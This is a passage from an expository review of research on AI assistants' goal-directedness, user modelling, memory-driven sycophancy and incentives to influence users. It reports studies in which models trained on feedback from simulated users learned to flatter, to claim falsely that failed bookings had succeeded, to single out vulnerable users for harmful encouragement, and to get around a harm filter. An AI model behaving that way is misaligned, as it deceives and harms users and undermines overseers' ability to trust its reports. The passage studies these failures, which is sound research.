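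The researchers gave language models a text-based world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained random error. In one task, it had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, so careful measuring helped. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible, which required reasoning. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while some actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages appeared among the updates. The last task combined all of these. To estimate each model's skills, the researchers tested it on the steps separately, then simulated how well it would do on the larger task if it performed every step as well as it had in those tests.

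They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once and built a poor tower.

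The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests the researchers were measuring a fairly stable trait. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not close the gap. The models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

Goal-directedness is one of the three pillars of agency in Bengio and colleagues' account of non-agentic AI, so a good measure of it would be useful. But this measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that a model may also have learned other aims in training, such as being helpful or keeping answers short, and that these can conflict with careful work. If version C gave a careless answer to a request for honest advice, it would score low, whether it had made little effort or had put pleasing the person first.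 A high score might mean only that the assistant was working hard for the user, so a regulator could not tell from either score whether the assistant was a tool.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, show how easily behaviour can suggest the wrong goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, find its way through small mazes. When a locked door blocked the path, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It seems likelier that the model had learned that keys usually matter in such puzzles than that it had a goal of collecting them. An assistant might similarly flatter people out of habit, even when flattery achieves nothing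 for it in the current conversation.

Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity. They could reconstruct from it a rough map of where the model represented itself and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Researchers can use such a map to judge a move against what the model represented, and some moves that look like a lack of effort may turn out to result from errors in how the model represented the maze.

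### Agency relative to a frame

The verdicts on the job assistant changed with what testers counted as the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this happens with every system. They start from a standard account in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. To check each of these, they argue, an observer has to make a commitment that the system itself doesn't settle:

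| Commitment | Why it is open | A possible choice for the job assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary | A person's stick can count as part of the person or of the surroundings | The model, its memory and any process that updates either from users' reactions |
| A set of causal variables for finding the source of an action | A different choice of variables can make an agent appear or disappear | Replies, users' feelings, ratings and return visits |
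| A principle for when a goal is meaningful | One could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of 20° | The rule for replying shifts towards whatever brings about the outcome |
| A standard for which changes count as adaptation | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs | A lasting change in how often it flatters people in the same situation |

Abel and colleagues call a full set of such commitments a reference frame and conclude that agency exists only relative to one. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. To identify the source of an action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues, who show that the same variable can count as a decision or a goal depending on which other variables are in the diagram. In a diagram that includes a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself and whether its reading is correct,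 the blueprint is the decision. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a matter of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have a memory but process information by a fixed rule. Class III systems process information by a rule that changes as a result of their own past activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

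This classification comes close to the distinctions among the three assistants, but it still depends on the frame, because someone has to decide where the memory ends and the rule begins. Version A combines a fixed rule with a memory of the current conversation, which puts it in Class II. Version B is also in Class II if its stored notes count as memory, but in Class III if they count as part of the rule. Version C is in Class III only if its training counts as part of the system. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, under Class III, although after training such a network can apply fixed weights to a changing state.

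Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They argue that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Version C might likewise pursue thumbs-up clicks, user satisfaction, or return visits. An experiment could distinguish some of these goals, for instance by simulating users who click thumbs-up on flattery but don't return, though finer distinctions would always remain untested.

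Their other reason applies especially to assistants that adapt. The usual diagrams contain one agent in surroundings that don't respond strategically. When two mice watch each other while looking for cheese, each has to guess how the other will respond to its guesses, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Similarly, a user who notices that an assistant flatters may discount its praise, and the assistant may then learn to flatter less openly. A test that treats either the user or the assistant as fixed leaves out the way each adjusts to the other.

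### Writing the frame into a rule

A rule can rest on a property that depends on a frame of reference. Speed limits work even though speed depends on the frame, because everyone measures a car's speed relative to the road. The analogy is limited, because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a formula for converting verdicts about agency. Abel and colleagues also leave open how to choose a frame. One principle they mention is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains what a system does.

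If a safety rule fixed the frame in advance, two laboratories testing the same product could get the same answer. The developer also could not choose a boundary after seeing the results to make the product look like a tool. With the choices in the table, version C would count as an agent even though its released weights never change.

The boundary has to be worded to include the people who choose what to release. Suppose a company stopped training on ratings but released several models to small groups of users each month and kept the one that brought the most people back. No model would learn from users, but the company would still be selecting replies for their effect on users.

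Even with a fixed frame, rule-makers might list the wrong outcomes to test. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system can score misleadingly low if it is highly goal-directed towards something nobody thought to measure. An assistant could score low for pursuing approval and return visits even though its training favoured replies that left people less sure of their own judgement. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a regulator can act on a positive result for a listed outcome.

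### Responding to users and being selected for effects on them

The tests support a distinction that survives the disputes over the word "agent". A system responds to its users if it treats different people or situations differently:

$$\pi(d\mid s)\neq\pi(d\mid s').$$

Here s and s′ are two situations, such as a user who is in a hurry and one who isn't. Almost every useful program responds in this sense, including a route planner that receives a new destination. A system is selected for its effects on users if the policy π itself would change when P(r | d, s) changed, where r is a person's reaction, so that people reacted differently to the same replies. As in step 3 of the mouse test, this dependence must also disappear once the replies no longer influence reactions.

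Version A is responding when it gives a shorter recipe to a cook whose guests arrive in twenty minutes. Version B is also responding when it brings up the user's earlier lonely move because it is relevant. But if it brings up the move because such reminders have kept this user talking, its memory has begun to select replies for their effects. Version C's training selects replies for their effects on users in general, and experiments with feedback training can show how strong that selection is.

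Selecting replies for their effects on users is not always bad. For example, developers could train an assistant on whether people were still glad of their decisions a year later. A system that only responds can still do harm, since it may produce a manipulative reply by accident, but the reply does not become more common because it worked. When a process selects replies for approval, a manipulative reply that wins approval becomes more frequent, even if nobody at the company notices the manipulation.

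## What language models represent about their users

An assistant that adjusts its advice to a person's mood needs information about that mood, whether or not any process has selected its replies for their effects. In version B, some of this information is easy to find because the stored notes are ordinary text. Version A has no stored notes, so if it represents the person with the job offer as anxious or well-off, that user model exists only in the numbers the program computes while it processes the conversation. Researchers need special methods to find it there.

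### Reading a model's activity with a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token (a word or piece of a word) has a long list of numbers attached to it, called activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations while they leave the model itself unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each activation a weight:

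$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}.$$

Here x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights and p is the probability that the user is, for example, over 64. Researchers adjust θ using conversations where the user's age is known, then test the probe on other conversations. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain enough information to work out the user's age.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for representations of the user in Llama-2-Chat-13B, a model that is now several generations old. They had no real conversations with labelled users, so they used 13,900 conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat role-played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After the user's last message, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and probed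 the model's activations at the end of it. The best probes were right at least 94% of the time. Accuracy tended to rise in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how well one can do without the language model by training a simple classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of short sequences of words and letters.

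| Attribute | Guessing the commonest answer | Chen and colleagues' probe | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender (two groups) | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education (three levels) | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status (three levels) | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

All four probe scores fall within the margin of error of the wording-only scores. This is less surprising given the instructions Chen and colleagues used to make the conversations, which for a male user, for instance, included "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." Some clues about the user also came from the writing habits of the model playing the user. When Garg trained his classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

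Garg's result shows that the probes' high accuracy isn't enough to conclude that the model has worked out who its user is. A photocopier that stores an image of a letter signed "Grandma" contains information about the writer's age, but it has no model of her. The result doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model. Testing that would require conversations whose wording doesn't give the answer away. Some probes do pass Garg's test. He also examined probes for whether a statement is true. Those that other researchers had trained on number comparisons scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where predictions from wording alone were no better than chance.

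### Changing what a model infers about someone

Even if a model's activations contain a fact about the user, the model may not use it. Chen and colleagues tested this separately by pushing the activations in the direction a probe had learned, for instance towards "high socioeconomic status". For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. When given pairs of replies produced under opposite settings, GPT-4 correctly identified which was which 93% to 100% of the time.

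In one case, the chatbot at first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A considerate travel agent might mention the cheaper flights first, but wouldn't deny that direct flights exist.

Garg's criticism does not undermine this experiment, which concerns changes in the replies rather than the accuracy of the probes. The experiment shows that such a direction can affect the replies. But an artificial push may be stronger than anything that occurs in an ordinary conversation, so the experiment does not show how much the direction normally affects them.

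*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model takes its user to be, which may differ from who the user is. The paper defines a model's "belief" as the probabilities it gives to the possible answers to a multiple-choice question about the user. The questions covered 13 attributes, including income, intent and apparent emotional state.

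They then took two frozen copies of the same model. The first copy reads a conversation, and a small learned map, A, compresses its activations h into 128 numbers. The second copy never sees the conversation. It receives only the multiple-choice question and whatever another learned map, B, adds to its own activations k:

$$v=Ah,\qquad k_{\text{new}}=k+Bv.$$

Training adjusts A and B until the second copy gives the same answers about the user as the model does after reading the conversation. All information specific to that user has to pass through v, so v is a compact user model that researchers can read and overwrite.

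The researchers built such maps for three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using about 58,000 conversations and prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, overwriting v flipped 78% of the answers they were trying to change. An equally large change to the raw activations flipped 21%, and an equally large random change flipped 13%. Overwriting v also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes, so the method is not very precise.

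Holmov and colleagues also give a reason to distrust experiments with planted clues. They trained probes on prompts with added statements about the user, and these probes were nearly perfect on similar prompts. The same probes scored only about 0.4, where 1 is perfect, on what the models inferred from natural conversations.

Averaging v over all the conversations gave something like a default user, who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning. Confidence was high only for the good intentions. A person who reveals nothing about themselves to version A may therefore still get advice suited to this default user.

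Inferred intent had the clearest effect on behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a standard set of harmful requests. Shifting its inferred user intent from adversarial towards benign, without changing the requests, reduced this to 62%. Changing the inferred gender had about as little effect as a random change.

"Intent" may be too exact a word for what the researchers altered. The directions for good intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and a friendly manner nearly coincided, so the shift changed all of them. More than half of the training examples were adversarial prompts, in which a suspicious user and a suspicious request tend to occur together. The shift may partly have made the request look harmless, and the gender control can't rule that out. The refusal experiment used only one small model, but it is still good evidence that something like a judgement of the user can influence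 what a model will say to them.

### How models represent the emotion in a message

Emotional state was one of Holmov and colleagues' 13 attributes. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, studied only emotion, in seven models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They collected about 400,000 short texts, mostly Reddit comments, and used a larger Qwen model to sort them into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. The same model balanced the categories by rewriting some neutral comments to express emotion and writing other comments from scratch.

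Zhang and Zhong's best probe, on Qwen3-8B, identified the right emotion category 81% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Asking the same model to name the emotion worked 79% of the time. The gap was much wider for the smallest model, where the probe was right 72% of the time and asking worked 51% of the time. A model's activations can therefore contain more information about a person's mood than its answers do. In the two models they examined layer by layer, the signal was strongest in the middle or later layers and slightly weaker at the end.

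Researchers used a probe to test whether the emotion of a user's message could still be recovered from the models' activations at each point in their replies, which ran up to 512 tokens. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, for hundreds of tokens, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

Garg's criticism applies here too, because angry comments usually contain angry words, and Zhang and Zhong did not test how well wording alone predicts emotion. The persistence result has a similar problem because a reply with a phrase like "that sounds frightening" reveals that the user was afraid, so the later activations may reflect the words of the reply rather than a lasting record of the user's mood. The labels also came from a model in one of the families they tested. The study is good evidence that information about emotion is available inside these models, but it doesn't show what they do with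 it.

In one experiment by Zhang and Zhong, Qwen3-4B without special instructions gave a sad-sounding reply to 56% of sad messages and a neutral reply to 83% of neutral ones. When they added the instruction "You are very emotional," sad replies to sad messages rose to 95%, but neutral replies to neutral messages fell to 21%. Most of the sad replies now went to people who weren't sad. A developer can therefore greatly change how a model responds to feelings by adding a single line, without any retraining.

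### What context and memory do to advice

Version B's user model includes notes that the system gives the language model along with the question. Researchers can study their influence without probes, by asking the same question with and without the notes.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models for sycophancy using real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, each ending in some form of "Was I wrong?". Forum members had judged the person to be at fault in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation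 history, and with a short memory profile made from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
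| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Jain and colleagues had two of the models describe each student's personality and asked the students how accurate the descriptions were. More accurate descriptions did not predict more sycophantic advice. Some models became more agreeable after reading unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student, with Llama 4 Scout rising by 15 points. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues suggest may have mattered more than the facts about the user.

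When the models explained policy issues, by contrast, they leaned towards a student's views only if they had correctly inferred those views. So an accurate model of the user seems to matter for slanting an explanation towards someone, though a language model can tell people they did nothing wrong without knowing much about them.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated these influences in a larger experiment on 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages, each in the voice of an invented person and designed to elicit agreement. They counted agreement as a failure only when the person's claim called for correction or qualification, because agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophancy.

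Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. A long run of science and coding questions by itself slightly reduced agreement.

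This may not conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that better understanding did not bring more agreement. Their dilemmas were unrelated to the particular student whose profile the model received, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to fit the person in the profile. A stored trait may matter most when it is relevant to the claim the person is making, as an old wish to live by the sea is relevant to a job offer from a coastal city.

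### How a memory can lose the correction

A memory system extracts short statements from conversations instead of storing the full text. It later retrieves some of these statements and adds them to the new prompt. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found that the extraction step can cause much of the harm.

Bensal and colleagues' benchmark, MIST, consists of invented conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception about science, medicine or morality. The model then answers a multiple-choice question on the subject. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context. On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation. When it read notes from a commercial memory system instead, the rate rose to 18.1% with Zep, 34.3%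 with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. The rates for science and medicine also rose but stayed below 4%.

The misconception alone can't explain the difference, because the full conversation contained it too. Mem0 mostly stored what the user had said and left out the assistant's objections. Later answers were sycophantic 43.7% of the time when the assistant had supported the user and 42.1% when it had criticised them. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had explicitly accepted the criticism. Version B could fail in the same way if it challenged someone's claim that they always fail in new places, stored only the claim, and treated it as background the next time they asked about moving.

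This failure can occur without the model predicting what will please the user or having a standing goal. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a summary that covered both sides of the conversation, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and scores on a separate test of factual recall did not drop. Memory can also improve answers. When the user had been right in the earlier conversation, the stored notes led the models to correct most of their initial errors on moral questions and around 40% of those on science.

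*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates. For each item, the researchers gave 18 models a list of 4 to 16 memories and a question that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on about 97% of the items meant to reveal sycophancy, and even the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%. These rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter the problem, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted an item as failed if even one of three answers was bad. The results do show that almost all models are prone to sycophancy when the memories are chosen to mislead them.

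PersistBench also includes questions for which the memories are useful. Skill at using them was only weakly correlated with sycophancy. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 4% of these questions but on every sycophancy item. Filtering the memories more strictly reduced sycophancy but made models fail to use helpful memories more often. At the strictest setting, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

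### When a forecast of feelings becomes steering

One could argue that a system stops being a tool as soon as it models its user's feelings, because a program that can predict how the user will react to advice can also choose its words to get a particular result. This is close to Yudkowsky's objection that an explainer that predicts the reader's response is already an agent.

But a user model is only a description, and what a system does depends on the calculation that uses it. Let û be the user model, a* the advice that the system has already worked out, e a possible explanation and y something that somebody would like the reader to do. Compare

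$$e_{\text{clear}}=\arg\max_{e}P(\text{reader understands }a^{*}\mid e,\hat u)$$

with

$$e_{\text{steer}}=\arg\max_{e}P(\text{reader does }y\mid e,\hat u).$$

Suppose û predicts that the person with the job offer will panic and stop reading if the first sentence mentions loneliness. A system aiming at clarity would use this prediction to place the loneliness later, where the person can take it in, while a system aiming to keep them at home would use the same prediction to open with it.

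Yudkowsky's objection still partly applies to the first calculation, which also selects words for their effect on the reader. That calculation is safer mainly because the system settles the advice before searching for words, and because the person can check their understanding by asking questions. A fixed rule of the kind Karnofsky proposed, such as using shorter sentences when someone seems tired, would avoid the search but still need a model of the user's feelings. Modelling feelings therefore doesn't by itself stop a system from being a tool, though it makes steering the user much easier if the system has some reason to do so.

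The standard developers train towards can unintentionally supply such a reason. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for 20 admirable values, including empathy and supportiveness, with no mention of sycophancy. The rule for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an AI judge that applied either these rules or rules for the opposite values. Copies trained towards the admirable values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites, and the difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. The test questions included no user profile, so the copies differed only in the standard used to train them.

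The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values they expected to produce it. Among 20 values picked at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. A rule that rewards supporting people by helping them face bad news might well have had the opposite effect. Using users' own ratings as the standard can also produce sycophancy.

It also matters which parts of a reply the user model can change. Testers could ask version B about the job offer twice, keeping the facts the same but changing the stored mood from calm to anxious. If the second reply gives a different figure for the rent, something has gone wrong, as it did with the flights to Hawaii. A gentler tone or a different order could either make the reply clearer or steer the user. A different recommendation is harder to judge, because feelings are often good reasons for a decision. For example, someone who dreads work has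 a reason to change jobs that someone content in the same job doesn't have.

The most informative cases are ones where a person's hopes conflict with the facts. If someone longs to move to the coast but the new salary wouldn't cover the rent, a system that uses their feelings to explain things clearly will tell them so kindly, while one that uses their feelings to win approval will talk mostly about living by the sea.

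## What happens when a system is trained on its users' reactions

A system trained on ratings can raise its score by giving people better answers or by changing people until they like the answers it already gives. It has an influence incentive when changing users would earn it a higher score than serving them as they are.

### Scoring better by changing the users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave one of the first formal accounts of the problem. Its main example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score either by learning to predict better or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Some changes that a system causes in its own data are desirable. For example, a good collision alarm makes its own predictions false because drivers brake when they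 hear it.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise the score. They call it "hidden" if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it would. For example, a recommender might score higher by driving readers away. If it learns only from the click it has just received, it cannot connect today's article with who visits next month, so this incentive is present but hidden.

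To find out what reveals such incentives, they built two very small test environments. In one, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns it half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns it a full point more in the next. Cooperating stands for changing the users in a way that lowers reward now and raises it later. The designers want a learner that considers only the current round, so it should defect. In the other environment, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Its best guess is zero for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict next time.

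Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended. In population-based training, many learners train in parallel and an outer procedure regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations trained this way often failed the tests, although each learner still looked only at the current round. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well because they benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so the outer procedure copied them.

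A company that tries several candidate models on users and releases the most popular one can favour long-term effects in the same way.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that changes its environment then leaves the benefits to the next learner. In the small tests this nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour, though with small populations and very frequent selection the learners still showed it up to 20% of the time.

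It did not work well in a simulated news service, where seeing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones and readers who disliked the selection came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate there, but also changed the readers more. This extra change appeared only when the recommender was right more than 60% of the time, so a weak system may pass a test that a stronger one would fail.

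A company could try context swapping, which moves users between candidate models during a trial so that no candidate's ratings benefit from habits it created. This would not help once a single model served everyone, because the model that formed a user's habits would also receive that user's later ratings.

### When the user's standards can change

Removing a system's incentive to change its users is different from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. The second incentive would be undesirable because it could lead an assistant to prevent its users from being convinced by a good argument. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) tried to work out what a system should maximise when its users' standards can change.

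In the usual mathematical model of a decision problem, a system in state s takes an action a, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed function R scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they judge events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),\qquad R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

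The function 𝒯 gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, so the system's action can affect both. Because the score now depends on θ, the same person can judge the same event differently at different times.

In their example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his normal state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. But seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates them at +100, and doing nothing returns him to normal. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at the time he gives them, the first conspiracy theory lowers the total by 100, the second brings it back to zero, and each later one adds 100. Over more than two rounds, the best policy for this objective is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time have roughly the same objective, since each click comes from the user as they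 are at that moment.

Carroll and colleagues define the incentive by comparing the person with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy π* that is best for that objective satisfies

$$P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi^{*})\neq P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where H is the number of rounds and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. This definition covers good teaching as well as manipulation. They then compared eight ways of defining what an aligned system should maximise.

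| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays after a few rounds |
| The person at the end, looking back | Converting Bob pays at once, because his earlier objections no longer count |
| The person at the start | The system holds people to old wishes, and may still change them |
| The person they would have become without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
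| The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| The person right after the next action | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the system can't plan ahead |
| One version of the person that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that version, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

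Each definition either permits some bad influence or is sometimes too cautious to be useful. Training on human ratings resembles the definition based on the person's final wishes, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Going by their original wishes can also lead to bad influence, although it sounds safer. If the person with the job offer longs to move in March, moves in May and hates it by July, a system that serves their wishes from March will keep encouraging them to stay.

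Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that optimizes only for the next click gains nothing by spending weeks reshaping someone's tastes, but it can gain from a misleading headline. If it optimizes over a whole year, misleading headlines count against it because they drive readers away, but slow influence becomes worthwhile. For a simple class of problems, Carroll and colleagues prove that influence becomes the best policy over a long enough horizon if the changed person gives higher ratings on average than the unchanged one ever would.

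These are toy examples with invented numbers, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues also assume that designers know how a person's standards change and what would have happened without the system. In practice, designers would have to estimate both.

We can't tell from the ratings alone whether a change is bad. Suppose the −100 came from someone who hates exercise and the +100 from the same person after they came to love it. The mathematics would be the same as in Bob's case, but many people would be grateful for the influence. Carroll and colleagues therefore think designers cannot avoid judging which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it.

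### How a user model makes flattery pay

A system can also exploit what some users already like. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's users rate flattery 1.0 and candour 0.2, while the other 98% rate candour 0.7 and flattery 0.4. The average ratings for three policies are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{candour for everyone:}\quad&0.02\times0.2+0.98\times0.7=0.690\\ \text{flattery for everyone:}\quad&0.02\times1.0+0.98\times0.4=0.412\\ \text{flattery for the 2\% only:}\quad&0.02\times1.0+0.98\times0.7=0.706.\end{aligned}$$

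If the assistant can't tell its users apart, training on ratings favours candour, because most users rate it higher than flattery. This also protects the 2% who prefer flattery. Once a user model lets the assistant identify that 2%, it scores best by flattering them, so training rewards manipulation only when the assistant has a user model. The average rating rises by only 0.016, which a company would see as a small improvement in satisfaction. Someone who checked a hundred random conversations would find flattery in about two of them.

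The user model doesn't have to be accurate. If p is the probability that a given user belongs to the 2%, flattering that user pays when

$$1.0\,p+0.4(1-p)>0.2\,p+0.7(1-p),\quad\text{or}\quad p>\tfrac{0.3}{1.1}\approx0.27.$$

The assistant should therefore flatter anyone who is more than about 27% likely to belong to the group, even though most people near that threshold would prefer candour.

Now suppose that users' tastes can change, and that ten flattering conversations turn someone who prefers candour into someone who prefers flattery. The assistant scores 0.4 instead of 0.7 in each of those ten conversations. It then scores 1.0 instead of 0.7 in each later one, so it recovers its loss after ten more. A procedure that scores conversations one at a time would not credit the early flattery for the later gains, but a company that compared two candidate models over a month of daily use might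 reward it.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training alone would produce such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, played by other language models that also rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to make replies from the best-rated conversations more likely and those from the worst-rated ones less likely. They repeated this until ratings stopped improving.

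| Task | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Supporting a user's wish to go on with something harmful, such as gambling | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed, which the user couldn't see | To claim that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user going ahead and having a good experience | To leave out the drawbacks |
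| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, every simulated user rewarded it. This is unrealistic for the therapy-like conversations, since many real people would appreciate hearing a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that experiment with a mixed population.

Each user now had background notes, much like version B's stored memories, that included their job, history and character traits. The notes for some users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target these users when their notes didn't mention gullibility.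 This is the same pattern as in the invented example, and here it emerged from training without anyone specifying it.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before the model trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the failed booking and instead learned to discourage people from going, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

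The set-up may have contributed to that last result. The error message also included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, which could have made discouraging the user an easier strategy to find. But the model used this strategy much more after training with the filter, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the change.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original model. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the tests showed no difference at all, because general tests seldom contain the cues that trigger manipulative behaviour.

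Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although the model's training had not involved written reasoning. In rare cases it included a plainly harmful motive. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so it can't establish whether the model had acquired a goal of winning approval.

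The main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers prompted language models to rate replies in certain ways, so the experiments can't show how many people would reward harmful advice. They show that if a few people do, and the model can recognise them, training can teach it to single them out and exploit them. The researchers considered the risky-choice task unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable. The effect also appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models tested are now old and small.

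### What real users' reactions taught a model

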